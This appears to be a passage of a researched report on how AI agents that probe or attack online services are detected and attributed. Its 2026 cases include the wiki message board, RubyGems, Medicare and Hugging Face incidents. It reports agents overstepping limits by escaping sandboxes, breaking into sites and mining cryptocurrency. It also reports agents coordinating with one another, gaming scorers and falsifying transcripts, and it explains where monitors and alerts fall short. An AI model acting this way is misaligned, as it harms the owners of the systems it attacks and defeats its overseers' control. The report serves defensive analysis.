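At first the combined method accepted any plausible name, so its accuracy also dropped to 8%. The researchers then had it ignore a name unless it already held samples of that model's writing, which raised accuracy to 79%. The test favored this fix, because all the false names belonged to models for which the method had no samples.

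A separate comparison suggests that paperwork may work better than prompt injection. Agents running on five models attacked the access-key server in its normal version and in versions that used a published prompt injection to ask for the model's name. The normal version got the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injections got it in none of 30. The agents sent 27 replies to the injections, but these were empty or gave false names. Those replies might still have helped a defender who, like Palisade, only wanted to know whether the visitor was an AI agent.

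The injections also made the agents suspicious. The researchers excluded runs in which a flaw in the laboratory set-up had revealed the decoy. In the remaining runs, every agent that met an injection recognised it as one, and in 12 of 21 runs the agent went on to call the server a trap. They continued the attack but warned their operator. None of the agents treated the normal request for a name as hostile during the attack, although in two of nine runs the agent called it suspicious when asked afterwards.

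### Can decoys stay convincing?

Agents can be prompted to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases with a specialised prompt and 19% without it. *Honeyval* (2026), a system for testing honeypots that use a language model to write their responses, accounts for this by normally letting the attacking agents report a decoy and leave.

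Pasquini and colleagues accept that any deception loses value once it becomes public, but reply that defenders can automate the design of new decoys and update them as models and harnesses change. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, makes a similar case. It shows that a short description is enough to make a language model imitate a programmer's computer or a smart fridge. It concedes that a skilled person would soon recognize these imitations as fake, but argues that AI-driven attacks give up stealth for speed and that AI systems lack the awareness to notice a trick.

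The argument about cost is stronger than the one about awareness, because the agents in *Say Shibboleth* reliably noticed prompt injections. Cheap decoys would help defenders even if agents learned to spot many of them, since an agent that avoids suspected traps will sometimes avoid a real server. Nobody has measured whether defenders can produce convincing decoys faster than attackers can teach their agents to recognise them.

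All the attackers in Pasquini and colleagues' main tests were AI agents, so the accuracy figures measure attribution, not how often a defender using the decoys would mistake a person for an agent. A simple script could hardly write a sensible change record, but a person could write one or ask a chatbot to do it.

The researchers have also put some of their decoys on the internet and recorded a few real attacks. In one of these, the decoy identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the tests. A declared name can reveal a model that the defender has never seen, but the defender has little to check the name against without samples of that model's writing.

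## What did public records reveal about the agents that probed websites in 2026?

In September 2026, researchers found extensive records of AI agents on services that, unlike honeypots, were not set up to attract them, including an old wiki, a library of software packages, a scanning service and a web archive. The agents had used these services to get around limits on what they could do online, leaving their requests and messages where anyone could read them.

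### Messages on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that people had almost stopped using. The agents were apparently supposed to read the web but not write on it, but they found that this wiki accepted posts through the same kind of request that a browser sends to open a page.

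Judging by the posts, the agents' task was to answer sets of factual questions, usually five, within a time limit. In one set, the agents believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question. After a break of about 43 minutes, they had only about a minute for a follow-up. With so little time, another agent's answer is valuable, and the agents pooled their results. They also shared ways around the restrictions on their network access. One agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ.

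Deleting the pages did not destroy the evidence, because the wiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters. It also publishes its visitors' network addresses. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June, and the agents' regular posting stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had discovered the wiki and probably intervened. If they are right, the company's investigators also left a trace, just by reading a page. The timing makes their conclusion plausible, but a list of visits cannot show what anyone at OpenAI did.

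### From the wiki to RubyGems

Other researchers used the posts to search for more agent activity. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and had it look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The volunteer group he belongs to soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that together found more than ten new sites, but adds that this behaviour did not amount to hacking.

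Wiedermann-Möller also discovered that agents had probably caused an earlier and more serious incident. On 11 and 12 May, more than 2,000 suspicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. Security companies examined the packages at the time but could not work out their purpose, since they collected information that UK local government websites already published.

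Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to agents working on a web-lookup task. Another site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, and the agents used this process to run their own code and fetch the pages they wanted. In a blog post of the same name, Willison (2026) quotes a comment in which one agent described its code as a malicious crawler for documents from Southwark, a London borough. The security companies could read the packages in May, but they did not have the wiki posts, which showed agents doing similar research.

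The agents also tried to exploit a flaw that RubyGems had not yet discovered to steal users' API keys, which let software act on a user's behalf. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the attempt succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's response that the agents' tasks were benign. Even if they were, that would not make the attempted theft harmless.

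### What the scanning service recorded

On 23 September, Cable and colleagues published an analysis of public scans from urlquery.net. They found about 30,000 scans from between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

The firmer evidence begins on 6 March, when an agent looked for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique. Many were for the same data sources the wiki agents used, and this traffic fell sharply on the same day as the number of wiki posts.

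The November scans include bursts of requests for theme park statistics and Thai government data. Cable and colleagues are less confident that these came from the same agents, because the methods were simpler. A person with a basic script might have made similar requests. Still, the requests went to some of the same sources that agents used later.

In three cases, agents working on tasks unrelated to security tried to break into a site after failing to get its data by ordinary means. Their methods included SQL injection (putting database commands into an input meant for ordinary data) and path traversal (asking a server for files outside the folder it is supposed to share). The agents made only a few attempts, and the scans contain no sign that any succeeded.

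A week later, Cable and colleagues published a second analysis. It drew mainly on the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt and added two attempted intrusions.

| Target | Dates in 2026 | Public record | Evidence of a link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | urlquery.net | No direct link |
| Data USA, a provider of public data | 28 May | urlquery.net | Linked to the wiki agents |
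| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Arquivo.pt | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Arquivo.pt | Tags beginning "oai" in some requests |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | urlquery.net | Linked to the wiki agents |

The second analysis also found agents probing many other US government sites without trying to hack them. These included sites of the White House, the Department of Justice and several state agencies. The agents sometimes broke the sites' usage policies, but in these records they never obtained anything that was not already public.

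### Working out the question behind 200,000 requests

The Education Department case shows how much an observer can learn about an agent's purpose without seeing its instructions. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's database of school statistics, an average of more than two a second. They sent requests through Arquivo.pt, which stored the full web addresses. These addresses contained code numbers for the school year, the statistic and the state. Cable and colleagues worked out what the most revealing codes meant.

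| Field | Codes in the requests | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| School year | 9 | 2017–18 |
| Statistic | 130 | Students reported as victims of race-related bullying |
| State | 11, 28, 41 and 46 | Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia |

These codes match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-research questions that Google released for testing agents. The question is which of those four states had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 for each student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying.

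Eight numbers are enough to answer this question, the counts of counsellors and victims in each state. The agents made many extra requests because they did not know the codes and often tried them in order. But 200,000 requests is so many that probably either many agents were working on the same question or fewer agents were trying it repeatedly.

More than 10,000 of the requests carried an extra tag beginning with "oai". Cable and colleagues report that 99.6% of these used a combination of the three fields, and conclude that the senders were trying to answer the DeepSearchQA question. But the tagged request they give as an example has different codes in all three fields, so they seem to have counted any request that used the fields, whatever the values. Such requests could come from an agent trying to find the right codes or from one with another question about the same database. The codes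 in the table are therefore better evidence of the agents' purpose than the 99.6%.

The purpose of individual requests can be harder to infer. One request contained a basic SQL injection attempt, and in the 40 seconds before it the archive recorded a series of odd values in the state field. Cable and colleagues leave open whether the agent was looking for a weakness or just trying to find out how the field worked. The injection attempt had no "oai" tag, but it did use the code for 2017–18.

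The department's own log would presumably have shown these requests coming from the archive, not from the agents' addresses. Cable and colleagues told the department about the injection attempt on 25 September, and a spokesperson replied that it had seen no impact on its services.

### How strong is the link to OpenAI?

The match with DeepSearchQA does not identify the operator, because anyone can test an agent on public questions. The "oai" tags point to OpenAI, but they are weak evidence on their own. Anyone can type those letters, just as the scanners GreyNoise studied could call themselves ClaudeBot.

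An impostor is unlikely in this case. The letters "oai" appear in hundreds of RubyGems package names from May and in the Education Department requests from June, months before anyone had published a report for an impostor to copy. The labels also have a similar form. In the tagged request that Cable and colleagues show, the digits after "oai" match the Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970) 17 seconds before the archive saved the page. One of the RubyGems packages is named "oaitest" followed by the Unix time for a moment on 11 May. Programmers often use the time to make a name unique, so this similarity is only weak additional evidence.

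The strongest evidence is OpenAI's public confirmation that the wiki agents were its own. Researchers could then compare other activity with a group of agents whose operator they knew. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to that group because the targets, tactics and timing matched. In the RubyGems case, Willison found the resemblance to the wiki agents' files and methods more convincing than the package names.

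A match in tactics alone is much less informative, because agents running on other companies' models behave in similar ways. In October, Transluce added to its catalogue a volunteer's report about agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models. The agents had tried to get past bot checks and registration on the US Environmental Protection Agency's site during runs of public benchmarks, with no confirmed success. Another entry describes a workflow that split a program across 42 web addresses to answer a test question, and lists the model and operator as unknown.

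Library and Archives Canada recorded 899 requests for information on Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The requests resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents in their timing, use of Arquivo.pt and search for obscure data, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute them to the company. Canadian officials found no sign of a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

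OpenAI did not dispute the first report's general findings. A spokesperson said that much of the activity overlapped with cases the company was already investigating, and that its review would take months (Martin, 2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*). This statement does not confirm each case, but it makes the overall attribution more credible.

### The Australian Medicare portal

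On the day the first Transluce report came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had got into several Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. None of the three attempted intrusions in the urlquery.net data targeted this portal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. The urlquery.net scans of the institute's site date from 20 and 21 June, so they probably show a separate attempt.

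OpenAI found the activity in August while reviewing old agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. The model had also read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or other personal information.

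Before the text of this email became public, some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The code also seemed to publish some of the internal file names Albanese had mentioned. The files the agent wrote to the server might have been charts, which the portal created whenever a visitor asked for one.

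The later documents make this innocent explanation less likely. A guest entrance could explain why the agent needed no password, but not how it could make the server carry out instructions and create a test file. Services Australia's security team also confirmed on 15 September that a vulnerability existed. The portal may well have let the agent in as a guest, and the agent then exploited a flaw. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which outsiders would need to check this.

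Much of the criticism in Australia was about the delay. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the intrusion, which Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The email went to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency read it about 36 hours later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI also apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

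On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One recommendation is to consider making AI developers report safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as intrusions. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence.

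### What the public records leave out

Researchers found these agents because the agents happened to use services that publish their records. They could not see private scans on urlquery.net, or requests that agents sent directly or through a service that keeps no records, so Cable and colleagues could not rule out that some attempts succeeded unseen. Some of the agents' pages on the public wiki are also permanently lost, because the wiki did not save edits of 64 characters or fewer.

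OpenAI's notices suggest that outsiders have seen only a small part of the activity. At the start of October, the company said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). The two Transluce reports identified five attempted intrusions. These counts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's count covers possible access of any kind and some of the five attempts may not have involved its agents.

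The records also lack the agents' reasoning, which remained with OpenAI. Kitts and colleagues could read every surviving package but did not know why the agents chose to upload packages to RubyGems. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. The agent that called its own crawler malicious is an unusual case, and even there, outsiders cannot tell from the comment what the agent had been told about acceptable methods.

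A list of web requests cannot establish why agents started trying to break into websites. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to do so over one or more training runs. In November the agents may only have been using urlquery.net to look things up. By March they were finding ways around access limits, and by May they were trying to exploit vulnerabilities. These dates fit the training explanation, but they would also fit a change to a more capable model, or to harder questions that agents could not answer by ordinary means. OpenAI's training records might show which explanation is right.

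## Did developers notice when their own agents probed beyond their tasks?

Outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents in 2026 had only the traces the agents left on public services. A developer can also read its agents' tool calls and reasoning, and its own network logs. Even so, Alibaba's staff at first mistook their agent's activity for an ordinary security problem. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks but linked their agents to an attack on another company only after that company announced it.

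### An unexplained alert at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team trained an agent model called ROME using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. ROME ran its code in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. Both were reasonable guesses, because a firewall can show which server sent the traffic but not why.

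The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic. These actions were neither requested in the agent's tasks nor needed to complete them. In one case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address. It also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

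A match in time between alerts and agent activity proves less on a busier system. If agents had been running code half of the time, the chance that ten unrelated alerts would all fall in those periods is only about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). But on a system that runs thousands of episodes at once, some agent is always running code, so even unrelated alerts would all match. Logs of the agent's own actions are stronger evidence because they connect the traffic to specific episodes.

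The team's account gives no dates for the alerts, so outsiders can't tell how long the activity went unexplained. Afterwards the team searched all its logs for similar problems and sorted them into categories. It then built training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job in which changing protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut, and paired them with examples of an agent acting safely.

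### Warning signs at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is much better documented. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with help from a researcher from Redwood Research.

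Many of the agents in OpenAI's research environment were supposed to have no internet access. They could install software packages from an internal store, which ran on Artifactory. From May onwards, agents used this store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a piece of data. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

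| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on the package store, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store and scanned the internal network | Monitoring software flagged the scan. On-call staff linked it to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop |
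| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July | Staff discovered the intrusion into the store and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
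| 19 July | Spread through OpenAI's research systems | Monitoring software raised an alert, and staff began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

By OpenAI's account, the staff who investigated the scan in June already knew that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the board or why it mattered. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought the scan was part of the test, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software.

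In July, staff treated the problem mainly as a break-in to the package store. They closed the known routes, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. None of this changed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The first agents in METR's data started at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later.

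Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary from the same day, says they "should have".

### How long it took

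The technical report gives times for many of the events, so the delays can be calculated. The time the attack ended comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the package store | Sighting by an internal team, around 26 May | About 14 days |
| That sighting | OpenAI's link to the Hugging Face attack | About 55 days |
| Alert about the network scan, 27 June | First data taken from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 14 days |
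| First data taken from Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Last recorded action against Hugging Face, 13 July | OpenAI's alert on 19 July | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The last delay is the shortest, but in that time after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a storage service, took control of an underlying server, and created an administrator account on the package store. Responders deleted that account early the next morning.

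The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

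Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, finds it odd that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Without the alert about its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face might also have found out first, since it had a network name that led to OpenAI. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the name by 16 July, because its disclosure that day described the model behind the attack as unknown. The two companies eventually identified the attacker by comparing their partial records.

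### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with discovering the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate real problems from everyday noise in its security signals, and several of those signals taken together revealed the intrusion.

The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says Hugging Face detected the attack "earlier this week". The first data left the company's servers early on the previous Saturday, and it cut the agents off on the Monday, so it noticed within about two and a half days, while the attack was still going on. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

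Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had done. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

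In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The actions averaged about 160 an hour and were spread across many short-lived sandboxes. By 16 July the company was confident that an autonomous agent system was responsible, though it couldn't name the model.

Hugging Face probably noticed sooner than OpenAI partly because the same behaviour was more unusual on its systems. Nobody should have been running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents assigned to attack software. OpenAI also hadn't turned on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning for these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate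 and did not warn the researchers running the test.

### Agents that noticed one another

OpenAI's ExploitGym agents also found one another, even though each worked in a separate sandbox and was not supposed to know about the others. They did so through the package store from which they all installed software, which did not keep its users' activity separate. When one agent downloaded a package, others could see a record of it.

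Many of the agents that noticed these records had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were searching the store for a way to cheat. They realised from the downloads that other agents were working at the same time. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help where the others might look. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

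The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but joining the attack was common among them. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

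Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents took, but the evidence of why they took it was mostly in OpenAI's records. Even with those records, OpenAI and METR emphasized different motives. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. The agents expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

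METR's explanation is more convincing for the agents on the main board, because it draws on their messages as well as about 1,300 transcripts. It also shows why Hugging Face would have struggled to infer the agents' purpose from its own logs, since an agent looking for answers might well download the same files as one looking for the scoring method.

### Would probing have been a useful warning?

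After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions recorded in past training runs. It found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. According to OpenAI's summary, the probing mostly involved searching for hidden files or the code that grades a task, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the available tools. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

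These measurements benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident before it ran them on the old records. The results are good evidence that the records contained detectable warning signs, but weaker evidence that a monitor designed in May would have detected them.

Exploration is also a normal part of an agent's work. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach because its sandbox blocked the internet. It tried the links and looked for another copy of the files, which was normal, but it then went further and tried to break into the package store to get online. The attempt failed, but it came 18 days before other agents succeeded and 64 days before the first theft of data from Hugging Face.

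Another agent had to set the time shown on a post on a practice social media site, but the site's interface had no such setting. The agent explored its environment widely, found that it had far more control over the machine than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. Training rewarded it for completing the task, which encouraged it to do something similar again. OpenAI acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw, because developers often want clever shortcuts.

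In both cases, what the agent explored and what it did after hitting a limit are more informative than how much it explored. The task matters too. An agent has no reason to scan the internal network during a spreadsheet task. In a hacking test, someone has to check whether the scan went beyond the machine the agent was supposed to attack, and that requires knowledge of the test as well as the network log.

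An alert for every unusual probe would also have the same base-rate problem as other detectors. OpenAI's review covered millions of attempts at tasks. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless attempt in 10,000, a million attempts would produce 100 false alarms, and a single failed break-in like the one on 8 May could easily be missed among them. A rising rate of unusual probes over a whole training run is easier to notice, but it doesn't show which agent will cause harm.

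Developers can narrow the search by looking first at runs on tasks that no model has solved. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to use the board. Before any agent had attacked anything, a developer could know whether a run's task was unsolved and how much effort the agent was spending on reasoning.

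OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the estimate comes from the company that missed the attack, is based on a monitor improved since then, and doesn't include how many false alarms the team would have had to handle. The alert might also have come after the agents were back on the internet.

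Developers who notice probing also need a rule about what to do next. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff correctly traced the network scan to agents misusing the package store, so the alert was not false. If this rule had existed and covered that alert, staff would have had to pause the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

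### Checking transcripts against other records

METR found that roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it examined were falsified in places, so investigators also need network records that the agents could not alter.

The falsified entries that METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, yet METR found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI did not count these tests.

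METR could check its transcripts against the message board because the package store kept its own copy of the messages. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, it concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that they recorded only a little over 90% of that activity.

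A separate record is useful only if the agents cannot reach it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the systems around it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. The secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's logs were more independent of OpenAI, but the agents had also gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face's reconstruction covers only the actions it could recover.

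The investigators also depended on AI to read the records. Most transcripts were extremely long, and METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises. The team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR saw no specific case of the model lying about what it read, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made some of the behaviour look more innocent than it was.

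## How much does the ability to go unnoticed add to the risk from agents?

The harm an agent does depends on what it can do, how long it acts before anyone notices, and how quickly someone then stops it. Stealth affects only how long the agent goes unnoticed, so its importance depends on the other two factors.

### Why delay matters

Suppose an agent gets into a company's database of 100,000 customer records and copies r records an hour. If staff notice after D hours and need another R hours to cut it off, the agent takes

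r(D + R)

records, up to the 100,000 that exist. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Records copied per hour | Hours until staff notice | Hours to cut it off | Records taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and conspicuous | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Slow and stealthy | 1,000 | 48 | 1 | 49,000 |
| Fast and conspicuous | 50,000 | 2 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Fast and stealthy | 50,000 | 48 | 1 | 100,000 |

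Going unnoticed lets the slow agent take 16 times as many records. It makes no difference to the fast agent, which has every record after two hours, or to an agent that can't get into the database.

A delay in noticing an agent does more harm if the agent spreads. An agent that starts on one machine and doubles its number of machines every six hours has 16 after a day and 256 after two, so the first day of delay adds 15 machines and the second adds 240. But some harm, such as deleting a database, takes a single step, and noticing it quickly does not undo it.

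### Stealth in published risk assessments

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents used inside these companies were plausibly both able and motivated to launch a small "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents operating on their own without any human knowing.

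Developers mostly discuss detection as a safeguard. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring the full record of what an agent does, including its reasoning. Against criminal users, OpenAI combines trained refusals and automatic filters with offline work to find and disrupt abuse. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that its monitoring has limitations.

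Risk assessments also present their findings as conditional on weak detection. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarises outside tests in which the model could by itself attack small company networks with no active defences, little monitoring and slow response.

### Do tests of attacking agents count alerts?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The test had no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, again on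 an undefended network.

Alerts could change these results a lot or a little. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance that a defender would notice and stop the attack, an agent able to perform every step would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time. The 5% and 1% rates are invented, and the test does not show which is closer to the truth.

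Some newer tests include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Some of the networks had honeypots or antivirus software, and some had an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and the other five solved between 6% and 15%. The agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in logs, although they sometimes recovered after antivirus software removed their files. The score counts machines taken over, so an alert lowered it only if a defence then hindered the agent. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) also tests agents on a live network with protective software switched on.

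StealthBench scores discretion directly, but it has no live defenders. Dawson and Wood found that agents completed the task without a lapse in discretion in 43.8% of runs, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 53.8%. Models that completed more runs were not always more discreet. GLM 5.2 completed 87% of its runs, and 58% of those completed runs had no lapses. Trinity Large completed only 41%, but 85% of those had no lapses.

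The choice of tasks could explain much of that difference. Every run on one task was a clean success, while no model had a clean success on four others. A weak model that completes only the tasks with an obvious clean solution will look discreet. Some of the lapses, such as deleting a target's data, are also more careless than conspicuous. Three of the models tested served as the judges, and no human experts checked their verdicts.

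*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular, provides the most direct evidence that attack skill and stealth can develop separately. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

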